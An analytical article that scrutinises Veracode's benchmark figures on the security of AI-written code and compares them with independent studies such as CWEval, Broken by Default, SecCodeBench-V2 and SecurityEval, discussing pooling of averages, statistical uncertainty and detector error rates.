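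Comparing models from the same family avoids some of these difficulties, because they share a developer and usually a generation. The October 2025 list contains six such families:

| Family | Smaller models | Largest model listed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 20b: 57% | 120b: 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | Nano: 52% | GPT-4.1: 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash: 51% | Pro: 59% |
| GPT-5 | Nano: 65%, Mini: 72% | GPT-5: 70% |
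| Qwen3 Coder | 30B: 50% | 480B: 50% |
| Claude 4 | Sonnet: 53% | Opus: 50% |

Only gpt-oss and Qwen3 Coder have published sizes, which appear in their names in billions of parameters. For the others, the order follows their developers' marketing. In three families, the larger model scored seven or eight points higher, a difference of about six tasks. In the Qwen family, a model 16 times as large scored the same. Six families are too few for a firm conclusion, but their scores suggest that Veracode's averages may have hidden a real advantage for larger models in some families as early as 2025.

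Vonk concludes from the October 2026 results that the most expensive model now writes the safest code, and that security is becoming something developers buy. The results support this only weakly, because the gap between large and small models was four points, while the gap between the best and worst individual models was 29. A higher price did not guarantee a better score in the earlier results either, since GPT-5 Mini, which OpenAI sold as a cheaper version of GPT-5, scored two points higher than GPT-5.

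## How far the averages show change between model generations

In July 2026 Veracode announced that the security of AI-written code had "stalled", and in October it announced the "first meaningful gain". Both claims depend on the headline averages, which do not match the figures for each flaw and language that Veracode published with them. Between July 2025 and October 2026 the headline average rose seven points, while the average of the four flaw rates rose only 2.5 points.

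### Headlines that do not match the breakdowns

Each flaw accounts for 20 of the 80 tasks, so a model's overall score should equal the average of its four scores by flaw, provided that all its code compiles. For example, a model that passes 18, 16, 4 and 2 of the 20 tasks for each flaw scores 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%, which average 50%. It passes 40 of the 80 tasks overall, which is also 50%. The same is true of the four languages, and of averages over any number of models.

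| | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline average | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| Average of the four flaw rates | 47.9% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Average of the four language rates | 50.7% | 51.5% | – | 52.9% |
| Headline minus flaw average | 7.1 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 11.6 |

Vonk found that the 18 leaderboard scores for October 2026 average 62.1%, which agrees with the headline figure, but that both breakdowns come out about ten points lower. He suggested that Veracode might weight the categories differently or use unequal numbers of tasks. The earlier editions have the same mismatch, but it is smaller.

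Weighting is an unlikely explanation for the October gap. Java had a pass rate of 31%, and the other three languages averaged about 60%. Even without Java, the average would be almost two points short of 62%, so Veracode would also have had to give more weight to the best of the other three languages. For the results by flaw type to average 62%, about 53 of the 80 tasks would have to test for SQL injection or weak cryptography, instead of 40.

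Code that fails to compile can also make the breakdowns differ from the headline rate, because Veracode scores only code that compiles, so a model's rate for one flaw may come from fewer than 20 tasks. This may be why the language rates average 2.5 to 2.8 points higher than the flaw rates. But the newest models' code nearly always compiles, so their headline rates and breakdowns should agree almost exactly.

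### A possible explanation

The most likely explanation is that the 2026 headline figures cover only the latest models in each edition, while the breakdowns pool every model Veracode has tested since the series began. This is an inference from the published figures, and Veracode has not confirmed it.

The leaderboard scores are consistent with the headline averages. In October the scores average 62.1%, and the headline was 62%. For July, Veracode and eSecurity Planet published enough of the 11 scores to set limits on their average. One model scored 68%, two scored 62% and six scored between 50% and 53%, so the remaining two must have scored between 54% and 62%. The average of all 11 is therefore between 54.5% and 57.4%, and the headline was 56%. The spring edition had no leaderboard, but its 55% average fits Veracode's descriptions of the models, which put the Claude models still at about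 50%, Gemini 3 at 55–60% and the new GPT models close to GPT-4.1's 59%.

The July breakdowns, however, cannot describe those 11 models. Veracode reported averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose models. Every model should belong to one group or the other, so the overall average must be between 51% and 52%, which is below the lowest possible average for the leaderboard.

The July headline figures cannot cover all the models since 2023 either. They include a syntax pass rate of 99.9%, but according to Veracode's spring post, the earliest models' code compiled only about half the time. Ten such models in a pool of 150 would bring the average below 97%, even if every other model's code always compiled. The 99.9% must therefore describe recent models, and the 56% reported with it presumably does too.

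A large pool of older models hides almost any improvement among new ones. Suppose that 100 older models average 51% and Veracode adds 18 new ones that average 62%:

```
(100 × 51% + 18 × 62%) / 118  =  52.7%
```

The new models are 11 points better than the old ones, but the pooled average rises by only 1.7 points.

The breakdowns moved by about as much as pooling would predict. By spring 2026 Veracode had tested more than 150 models. Starting from that edition's breakdown averages and adding the 11 models from July and the 18 from October gives:

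```

predicted   published
flaws:      (150 × 49.0 + 11 × 56 + 18 × 62) / 179   =     50.7%       50.4%
languages:  (150 × 51.5 + 11 × 56 + 18 × 62) / 179   =     52.8%       52.9%
```

The fit is close, although "over 150" is imprecise and Veracode rounded the spring rates. The change from July 2025 to spring 2026 fits less well. If the first edition covered exactly 100 models and the next 50 had an average flaw rate of 56%, the overall average should have risen to 50.6%, but it rose only to 49.0%. The figures would match if the first edition covered about 130 models, which is consistent with "over 100", but no other evidence supports that number.

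Pooling would also explain a puzzle that Vonk raised about cross-site scripting. The three-point rise in its pass rate in October accounts for less than one point of the six-point rise in the headline rate. If 15% and 18% are averages over roughly 161 and 179 models, the 18 newest must have passed about 45% of the cross-site scripting tasks to raise the average that much. Rounding makes this estimate uncertain by about nine points either way, but it is plausible because GPT-5.5 scored 50% on these tasks in Veracode's August test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%.

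In that case, the newest models would avoid cross-site scripting in about nine tasks out of 20, compared with a published average of 3.6 that mostly reflects old models. By the same calculation, they would avoid log injection in about 18% of tasks, compared with a published average of 12.6%. The contrast between the two flaws would remain, but the improvement in cross-site scripting would be much larger than in Veracode's own figures.

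The gap in the first edition between the headline figure of 55% and the breakdowns remains unexplained. Veracode stated that the 55% covered all languages, flaws, tasks and models, so the breakdowns should have described the same set. The averages for small, medium and large models, all about 51%, do not match the headline either.

The 55% may have been the level of the most recent models at the time. The October 2025 list includes six models released in April and May 2025, just before the first edition, and their scores average 55.3%, though with only six scores this could easily be a coincidence. Compilation failures might also have contributed, since the first edition included many early models. But they would account for the whole gap only if code for the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks compiled just two-thirds as often as code for the other tasks, and Veracode gave no syntax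 pass rates by flaw.

### What "stalled" can mean

Veracode's July press release describes the 56% pass rate as an average over more than 100 models, and the report's web page refers to models "tested over four years". The Next Web repeated the figures, writing that Veracode had tracked more than 100 models and that pass rates had "not moved off 56%".

If that description were right, the lack of movement would mean very little, because the average would barely change with almost any realistic improvement in new models. Adding 11 models to a pool of 150 with an average of 51% would have raised the average to only 52.5%, even if all 11 had scored 73%, the best result any model has achieved so far.

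The rise to 62% three months later would also be implausible if both averages covered every model tested. To lift the average of 100 models from 56% to 62%, 18 new models would have to average 95%, and with a larger pool they would need more than 100%. The two headline figures are therefore comparable only if both cover recent models alone. If the July figure did cover more than 100 models, the six-point rise compares two different kinds of average and does not measure progress.

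If both averages cover recent models, "stalled" means only that the models Veracode tested in July 2026 were, on average, about as likely to write insecure code as those it tested in the spring. A company that picked one of the 11 models at random would have gained almost nothing in security by waiting. Individual developers may still have improved their models.

Veracode has somewhat better evidence for its longer-term claim that security has hardly changed since 2023. Its graphs show each model once, at its release date, so older models are not counted again in later periods. Spring 2026 models still scored close to their predecessors, and Veracode described scores as "hovering between 45% and 55%" throughout. But the red line in the original graph is a single trend fitted to all the models, so a jump among the newest 20 would barely tilt it when well over 100 older models are also included.

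The earliest scores may also be too high, since they leave out the code that did not compile, and that would hide some progress.

### Following one developer at a time

Comparing successive models from the same company avoids the problem of a changing field. Anthropic and OpenAI have had models in every edition since October 2025:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1: 49%, Sonnet 4.5: 50% | GPT-4.1: 59%, GPT-5: 70% |
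| Spring 2026 | Claude 4.5 and 4.6: level with earlier models | GPT-5.1 and 5.2: close to GPT-4.1 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8: 62% | GPT-5.5: 68% |
| August 2026 | – | GPT-5.6 Sol: 70% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 73% | GPT-6-Sol: 73% |

Anthropic's models stayed at about 50% from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude 4.6, then gained about 12 points with Opus 4.8 and another 11 with Opus 5.5. Out of 80 tasks, that is roughly 40 passes, then 50, then 58. The move from the mid-sized Sonnet to the larger Opus line does not explain the gains, because Opus 4.1 scored 49%.

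OpenAI's models improved earlier and less steadily. GPT-5 was 11 points better than GPT-4.1, the next two models apparently lost most of that gain, and GPT-5.5 recovered it. GPT-6-Sol, which came more than a year after GPT-5, was three points better than GPT-5. Its improvement is 14 points when measured from GPT-4.1 but one point when measured from GPT-5 Mini, which scored 72%.

Between the spring and July editions, Anthropic's best result rose by about 12 points and OpenAI's by about nine. Veracode announced the July edition with the word "stalled". The headline average rose by only one point because the field also included many weaker models. Apart from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.8, the eight models on the July leaderboard must have averaged about 53%.

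These sequences are not a fair sample of the industry, however, because Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in October 2026, and a winner's past results will usually show improvement. Other companies' results are flatter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59% in October 2025, and Gemini 3 scored between 55% and 60% the following spring. Alibaba's two Qwen3 Coder models scored 50%, and so did its Qwen3.7-max in July 2026, although the first two are coding models and the third is general-purpose. Veracode's figures support the claim that two leading developers now produce models that write safer code by default, but not the claim that newer models in general do.

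Differences in how Veracode ran the models could also account for part of the change. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 18 points higher than the non-reasoning GPT-5-chat, a larger gap than most of those between generations. If Veracode let Opus 5.5 reason for longer than Sonnet 4.5, some of Anthropic's improvement would come from that setting. Users would still get safer code, but they might have gotten some of the improvement by letting the older model reason for longer.

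The choice of models affects the headline average even more directly, since the average can change while every model writes the same code. Without the four leading OpenAI models, the October 2025 list would have averaged 53.8% instead of 56.6%.

The rise from 56% to 62% could include an effect of this kind, since part of it may, as Vonk points out, simply be "newer, stronger models joining the list". Some weaker models probably left the list as well. If Veracode had kept all 11 models from July, with the same scores, and added seven, one of the seven must have had October's lowest score of 44%, which was well below any score in July. Even if the other six had all scored 73%, the average of the 18 would be only about 61%. So Veracode must have dropped some of the July models, unless their scores rose when it retested them.

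To measure progress, Veracode would need to test one comparable model from each of the same developers in every edition. The published scores allow this only for Anthropic and OpenAI. Retesting the same models would not help, because an unchanged model should keep roughly the same score. The next section describes what independent researchers found when they compared successive generations of models.

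### How much of the change could be chance

Differences of one or two points between models are at most a task or two. But the larger uncertainty is that another set of 80 tasks, with the same flaws and languages, would have given a different score. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of all such tasks, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a score of 55% it is:

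```
√(0.55 × 0.45 / 80)  =  0.056, or 5.6 percentage points
```

A model's score on the sample will be within one standard error of its true rate about two-thirds of the time, and within two standard errors about 95% of the time. So a model that scores 55% could have a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 66%. Of the 11 models in the July edition, only GPT-5.5 scored outside that range.

This calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty because it assumes a random sample of tasks. Such a sample might contain 30 log injection tasks and only 10 SQL injection tasks, which would lower the score a lot, but Veracode always uses 20 of each. Accounting for this with the July 2026 flaw rates reduces the standard error to about 4 points. Comparisons between models are even less uncertain because every model gets the same tasks, so an unusually hard task lowers all their scores.

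On the other hand, the formula assumes that the 80 tasks are independent. The five tasks for a given flaw and language are probably similar, and a model that can clean text for a web page in Python may pass all five. If so, the test provides less information than 80 independent tasks would, and the standard error is larger than the formula gives. Veracode has not published results for each task, so outsiders cannot work out which effect is stronger.

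Anthropic's improvement is too large to be chance alone under all but the most pessimistic of these assumptions. The score rose by 23 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 5.5. If we ignore that both models had the same tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so the rise is about three standard errors. The two intermediate steps, of 12 and 11 points, are each only about one and a half standard errors. Either step could be partly chance, but it is unlikely that both were.

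The 14-point difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-6-Sol is just under two standard errors, which suggests a real change but doesn't establish one. The three-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6-Sol amounts to two or three tasks, too few to support a conclusion about progress.

The top scores on a leaderboard also call for caution because, when several models are equally good, the one that comes first has usually been lucky with the tasks or with its answers. The 73% scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol are therefore more likely to be slightly too high than too low, as was GPT-5 Mini's 72% a year earlier.

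Chance affects the headline averages less, because random variation in individual answers partly cancels out across 11 or 18 models. Chance in the choice of tasks does not cancel out, but it should affect both editions similarly because Veracode used the same tasks each time. That leaves variation between models. Scores on the October 2025 list typically differ from their average by about 7 points (the standard deviation). If Veracode had drawn 11 models and then 18 at random from a field with that spread, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 2.6 points.

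The observed rise of six points is more than twice that, so it is probably not just an accident of which models were on the list. But Veracode chooses prominent new releases rather than a random sample, and a deliberate choice can shift an average by more than this calculation allows for.

Veracode's phrase "first meaningful gain" reasonably describes the headline average, but it does not hold for individual models. In spring 2026, Veracode had already called the GPT-5 series' scores of 70–72% "a meaningful improvement over the standard 55%".

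Veracode's claim that 73% broke a previous high of 68% also conflicts with its other statements. In November 2025, it announced GPT-5 Mini's 72% as the highest score to date, and its summary of the July 2026 findings again gave 72% as the score of "last year's leader".

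## Independent tests of short generated programs

Researchers tested AI-written code for security flaws well before Veracode's first report. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 tasks built around known types of flaw, and about 40% of the programs it wrote were flawed. When Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023, the share was about 27%, according to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026). The drop suggested that Copilot was improving, but two measurements of one product are weak evidence of a trend.

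*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest independent counterpart to Veracode's series. It covers 32 models from seven developers over three generations. Like Veracode's tests, it used short tasks that do not mention security, but it ran and attacked every program, whereas Veracode only scans the code.

### How the October 2026 study works

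The tasks come from CWEval, a public benchmark that Peng and colleagues released in 2025. It has 119 tasks covering 31 types of flaw. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) lists 31 tasks in C, 21 in C++, 19 in Go, 23 in JavaScript and 25 in Python. Only JavaScript and Python are also in Veracode's test, so 71 of the 119 tasks are in languages that Veracode does not cover.

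In each task, the model writes one standalone function. It receives part of a source file, including the function's name and inputs, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. A functional test then checks that the completed function does what the comment describes, and an exploit test gives it an input crafted to trigger one particular flaw. For example, the exploit test for a function that writes messages to a log could use a message containing a line break.

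Santos de Moura and colleagues had each model attempt every task 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs. Their main measures, in plainer terms than theirs, are:

```
functional pass rate     =  programs that pass the functional test / all programs
correct-and-secure rate  =  programs that pass both tests / all programs
gap                      =  functional pass rate - correct-and-secure rate
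flawed share             =  gap / functional pass rate
```

If 90 of 100 programs work and 60 of those also withstand the attack, the two pass rates differ by 30 points, and 30 of the 90 working programs, or 33%, are flawed. A program that does nothing lowers both pass rates, whereas in Veracode's test it can count as secure. For this reason, *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, recommends scoring whether code works and whether it is secure together.

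### Newer models are safer, by very different amounts

At one attempt per task, the newest flagship model from every developer had a higher correct-and-secure rate than the oldest one tested. The gap narrowed much less evenly:

| Developer | Oldest flagship | Middle | Newest | Change in gap, oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 2026) | −17.5 points |
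| DeepSeek | V3 (Dec 2024) | V3.2 (Dec 2025) | V4 Pro (Apr 2026) | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1 (Dec 2025) | M2.5 (Feb 2026) | M3 (Jun 2026) | −5.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 (Apr 2025) | Qwen 3 Coder (Jul 2025) | Qwen 3.5 (Feb 2026) | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 (Jul 2025) | GLM 4.7 (Dec 2025) | GLM 5.2 (Jun 2026) | −4.6 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (Nov 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | Kimi K2.7 Code (Jun 2026) | −3.7 |
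| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026) | −2.7 |

MiniMax's three models span less than six months, while OpenAI's and Google's span about two years, so the table does not rank the developers by how fast they improve.

All the changes except Google's are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the study makes 14 such comparisons at one attempt, two per developer, so one or two could be significant by chance. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, only OpenAI's and DeepSeek's improvements would remain significant.

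Google's result looks like a failure to improve, but it mostly reflects the choice of measure. The share of its programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. Combining those figures with the published gaps gives the rest:

| | Works | Works and is secure | Gap | Flawed share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 38% | 31 points | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 28 points | 30% |

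Someone who asked a model for one program in 2026 was much more likely to get a safe, working one than in 2024, and a working program was less likely to have a security flaw. The gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also safe hardly changed, because the increase in working programs offset the lower rate of flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues make the first point themselves, noting that Google's models improved more in security at one attempt than any other company's.

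Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the widest gap among the newest flagships, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the narrowest, at 13 points. OpenAI made all of its progress between GPT-4o, which had a gap of about 30 points, and GPT-5, which had a gap of about 10. Its next flagship did slightly worse.

Santos de Moura and colleagues also calculated results for 50 attempts per task, counting a task as solved if at least one program worked and was secure. With 50 attempts, Google's gap narrowed by 10.7 points. The middle models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI did significantly worse than their predecessors, apparently because they stopped producing any secure answer to some tasks. The single-attempt figures are closer to ordinary use, since few developers ask for 50 versions of a function and test them all.

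### Flagship and compact models

Eleven of the 32 models are compact versions, meaning smaller models, or cheaper ones where the developer does not publish sizes. The study compares each with its flagship at one attempt and at 50, making 22 comparisons. The difference was not significant in 13 of them, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine.

The exception was the compact Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap was 4.8 points narrower than that of the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison slightly favors Flash, because Google released it six months later. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol came out on the same day, and the gap for Luna, the compact model, was 6.3 points wider. Luna was also less secure than the older GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 flaws that the study examined in detail.

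DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote working code almost as often as V4 Pro, but its gap was 5.9 points wider. Anyone choosing between the two on functional tests alone would have seen little difference.

### Flaws that persist and flaws that return

The share of programs with log injection flaws remained close to 100% in every model family, generation and size. The same was true of HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) in almost all of them. In this closely related flaw, an attacker puts line breaks into the headers that a web server sends with a page and so gains control over the rest of the response. Models often checked that the header was text but used it without removing the line breaks. GPT-5 was the main exception, securing more than half of its working programs against response splitting.

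In the cross-site scripting tests, the share of flawed code fell to zero for OpenAI's flagship models and fell a lot for models from Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax. It stayed at the maximum for Alibaba's models and rose for Moonshot AI's.

Some newer models introduced flaws that older ones had avoided. In one task, a function has to search a text for a pattern that the user supplies. The older models wrote a plain text search. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the pattern as a regular expression, which is written in a small language for describing text. This makes the search more general, but that generality also lets an attacker write a pattern that takes so long to match that it ties up the program.

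The programming language mattered at least as much as the model for some flaws. When a program checks a signed token, for example, it should require a particular signing algorithm. Among working programs, 73% in Go and 71% in C did not, compared with only 4% in Python, because the Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it decodes a token. For 27 of the 32 models, C had the highest share of flawed programs. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost eliminated cross-site scripting in Go and Python, where cleaning text takes a single function call, but the flaw appeared in all of its working C programs, where it would have had to write the cleaning function itself.

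### Comparison with Veracode's results

In Veracode's test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 70%, 11 points higher than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 70%. Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same pattern with different tasks and a different way of detecting flaws.

CWEval's results also support Veracode's finding on log injection, which models avoided in only about one in eight of Veracode's tasks. Veracode's scanner might have flagged harmless code, but in CWEval the attack succeeds. Both results depend on the assumption that the function itself must clean the text.

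Alibaba's results are consistent too. Three of its Qwen models scored 50% in Veracode's test, which is what a model would score if it never cleaned text but avoided the other two flaws.

On size, Veracode's averages and the new study seem to conflict, as Veracode saw essentially no effect in July 2026. The individual scores do not conflict. Three pairs of models appear in both tests:

| Pair | Veracode, October 2025 | CWEval, one attempt |
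|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Pro 8 points better | Pro's gap 8.2 points narrower |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 | mini 2 points better | no significant difference |
| Qwen 3 Coder, 30B and 480B | equal | no significant difference |

The main disagreement is over whether progress has "stalled". Veracode's average barely changed in the year to July 2026, while the October study found that every developer it followed had improved. Part of the difference arises because the October study compares newer models with older ones from the same developer, as the previous section did for Anthropic and OpenAI. Its wider range of flaws probably matters too. By 2025, the better models had little room to improve on two of Veracode's four flaws, and progress on the signature checks or file handling in CWEval would not affect their Veracode scores.

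Anthropic's models may be an example. Santos de Moura and colleagues left them out because Cannavale and colleagues had already tested four versions each of Claude Sonnet, GPT and Meta's Llama on CWEval. The gap narrowed significantly for Claude and GPT but not for Llama, whereas Veracode found no progress from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. Cannavale and colleagues concluded that models had become "smarter, but not safer", which sounds like Veracode's conclusion but refers to the gap. On their own figures, the gap for GPT fell from 36 points to 14.

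The new study cannot check Veracode's lowest result by language, because CWEval has no Java tasks.

### Limits of the October 2026 study

CWEval is public and older than most of the models, so its tasks and tests may have been in their training data, which could make newer models look better than they are. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that such exposure cannot explain the flaws that persisted. It is also unlikely to account for the jump in OpenAI's results, which appears on Veracode's unpublished tasks too.

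The models also changed in several ways at once. The first OpenAI and Google models answered directly, while the later ones were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But DeepSeek's models also improved, and the study ran all of them without reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than twice the size of V3, which may have helped, but V3.2 is the same size as V3 and still did better at 50 attempts.

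With 100 attempts per task, random variation between answers has little effect on the overall figures, but the choice of the 119 tasks has a larger one. Several types of flaw have only one or two tasks, so a model's "regression" on one of them may come from a single function. The standard error of Google's 2.7-point change is about 4 points, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of 5 points.

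The tasks also leave out everything around the function. Other benchmarks have broader tasks. Those in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), for example, range from a single function to rebuilding a source tree.

### "Broken by Default"

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, April 2026) reports much worse results. It tested seven models on 500 prompts each and found a flaw in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 62.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest, at 48.4%. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI and used its tool, COBALT, to detect the flaws, so they have much the same commercial interest as Veracode.

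The prompts fall into five groups of 100, all chosen because a careless answer would be insecure. The flaw rates were 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for input handling, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography. A typical flaw in the first two groups is this line of C:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The program reserves memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, a result that reaches 4,294,967,296 wraps round to zero. If `n` is 1,073,741,825, multiplying it by four should give 4,294,967,300 but gives 4. The program then reserves only 4 bytes and writes more than a billion numbers, running past the end of that memory, which can let an attacker overwrite other data. The safe version checks the size of `n` first.

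COBALT looks for suspicious patterns such as this one, then translates some of them into formulas for Z3, a program that determines whether a formula can be true. Here the formula is true if `n` times 4 is smaller than `n` in 32-bit arithmetic. When Z3 finds a value that satisfies it, Blain and Noiseux count the flaw as formally proven. They report 1,055 such findings. Even if each is in a different program, they cover only 30% of the programs, so at least 26 of the 55.8 percentage points come from pattern matching alone.

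"Proven" also overstates what the method shows. Z3 proves a result about a formula in which `n` can take any value, but other code in the real program may limit `n`. Most current computers also calculate memory sizes with 64 bits, so the multiplication above does not wrap on them. The line is still poor practice and could be dangerous on a 32-bit device.

Blain and Noiseux attacked seven of the flaws to show that they are real. Six attacks worked, including an SQL injection that extracted every record from a test database. Python 3.12 blocked the seventh. Because they chose the seven themselves, the attacks confirm that some findings are exploitable but can't be used to estimate how many are not.

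The similarity between Blain and Noiseux's 55.8% and Veracode's 44% means very little. Blain and Noiseux count a program as flawed if COBALT finds anything wrong with it, while Veracode looks for one targeted flaw. The 55.8% is also an average of five groups of prompts. Two of those groups, which contain 40% of the prompts, cover arithmetic and memory errors that Veracode does not test. Without them, the average would be 42%.

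The models also differ between the two tests, and only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have individual scores in both. GPT-4.1 was eight points safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash in Veracode's test but about six points less safe in this one. None of the seven models in this study was a leading model by April 2026, so it provides almost no evidence on whether the newest models are safer. It does support the finding that models handle C badly, as does an earlier study by Tihanyi and colleagues, who used formal verification on 331,000 C programs from nine models and found at least 62% of them flawed.

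### SecCodeBench-V2

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, based their tasks on flaws that had occurred in the internal code of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The benchmark has 98 cases covering 22 types of flaw. Each case places the function to be written inside a complete small project. More than half of the cases are in Java, so the benchmark complements CWEval.

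Every case has four versions, in which the model writes the function or repairs an insecure one, with or without a hint about security. If its code fails the functional tests, the model receives the error messages and can try again, up to three times. Only working code goes on to the security tests. For flaws that are hard to demonstrate by attack, such as weak cryptography, a panel of AI models votes on whether the code is secure.

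One published case involves a function in Go that measures how long another computer takes to respond. The insecure version builds a command from the computer's address:

```go
exec.Command("bash", "-c", fmt.Sprintf("ping -c '%d' '%s'", count, host))
```

An attacker can submit an address followed by a command. The tests include several versions of this attack, each with a command that creates a file, and then check whether the file exists. Putting a semicolon between the address and the command fails here, because the quotation marks around `%s` make the shell treat everything between them as plain text. But a single quotation mark in the address ends the quoted text early, and the shell runs whatever follows as a command. A benchmark that used only the semicolon would have missed this vulnerability.

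The technical report contains no scores for models. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published some with its Qwen3.5 model, released in February 2026:

| Model | SecCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 57.5 |

Alibaba helped write the benchmark and built two of the models. The table lists the benchmark without a version number, so the scores may not come from V2. The scores also predate the models that led Veracode's October 2026 edition.

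Under the V2 rules, a model also loses points for code that doesn't work and for failing to repair code that somebody else wrote, so a score of 68.7 does not mean that 31.3% of its code is insecure. The score also counts a critical case four times as much as a medium one, and a high-severity case twice as much. There are 34 critical, 49 high and 15 medium cases, so the critical ones carry 136 of the 249 units of weight, or 55%.

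Log injection makes up a quarter of Veracode's test but one case out of 98 here. That may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro by six points in Qwen's table, while the Claude models of that generation scored slightly below Gemini 3 in Veracode's test.

### How much the detector matters

The tests so far have used different tasks and different detectors. Some researchers have run two detectors on the same code and found that the results can differ widely.

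The most striking example is SecurityEval, a set of 130 Python prompts that Siddiq and Santos published in 2022. They checked Copilot's answers for the flaw that each prompt targeted. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool, found the flaw in 18.46% of the programs, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. With one answer per prompt, that is 24 programs compared with 96. Inspectors can also be wrong, especially if they know which flaw to look for, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

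Meta's CyberSecEval, a benchmark from 2023, has a better detector. Measured against manual labels, it found 79% of the insecure code. This share is the detector's recall. A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of secure programs that it flags by mistake, and together the two determine what a test reports:

```
reported rate  =  recall × true rate  +  false-alarm rate × (1 - true rate)
```

Suppose a scanner catches 79% of insecure programs and reports flaws in 44% of all the programs it tests. If it never flags a secure program, the true rate of insecure programs is 56%. If it flags 10% of secure programs, the true rate is 49%, and if it flags 30% of them, the true rate is 29%. Without Veracode's error rates, readers can't tell whether the true rate is above or below its reported 44%.

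CodeQL's result on SecurityEval probably does not apply to Veracode's scanner. A detector that finds only a quarter of the flaws and raises no false alarms could not report a rate above 25%. Veracode's reported rate is higher, so its scanner must either find many more of the flaws or raise many false alarms. It more likely finds more flaws, because Veracode chose four flaws that the scanner detects accurately.

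More recent comparisons show that the problem has not gone away. Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *RiskyPy*, had two small models answer 101 Python prompts and ran two static analysis tools on the same answers. Bandit found no flaw in 9.9% of the programs from Qwen3-4B and 5.0% of those from Seed-Coder-8B. For Semgrep, the figures were 32.7% and 34.6%. Even the order of the models changed, although with differences of five programs and two, that could be chance. (The low pass rates are partly by design, since the prompts had to produce insecure code from another model before the researchers accepted them.)

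Blain and Noiseux ran a similar comparison on 250 programs from an earlier set of prompts. COBALT flagged 64.8% of them, and Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 7.6%. The paper's summary attributes the 7.6% to six tools, but the other four examined only parts of the set. Blain and Noiseux interpret the difference as flaws that the standard tools miss. That surely explains some of it, because those tools do not do the arithmetic needed to find an overflow. But nobody inspected all 250 programs by hand, so part of the difference could be false alarms from COBALT.

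The instructions given to a detector can determine a test's result. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) collected nine scripts from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to list at most five problems in each. It listed 45, the maximum allowed. After removing duplicates, Kahn and Hastings counted 12 to 14 types of flaw per model and concluded that no model was safer than the others. With that limit, however, a safer model would have had little chance to stand out.

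The percentages in the following table come from different detectors and count different things, so comparisons are safest within a row.

| Test | Unit counted | Detector | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, July 2026 | Code that compiles and has the targeted flaw | Veracode's scanner | Recent models | 44% flawed |
| CWEval, Santos de Moura and colleagues | Working but insecure programs, as a share of all programs | Functional and exploit tests | 32 models, 2024–2026 | 13–28% for the newest flagships |
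| *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux | Programs with any flaw found | COBALT, partly with Z3 | 7 models | 55.8% flawed |
| SecCodeBench, scores from Qwen | Weighted success at writing and repairing code (V2 rules) | Functional and exploit tests, AI judges | 6 models | Scores of 57.5–68.7 |
| SecurityEval | Programs with the targeted flaw | CodeQL; manual inspection | Copilot | 18.46%; 73.84% flawed |
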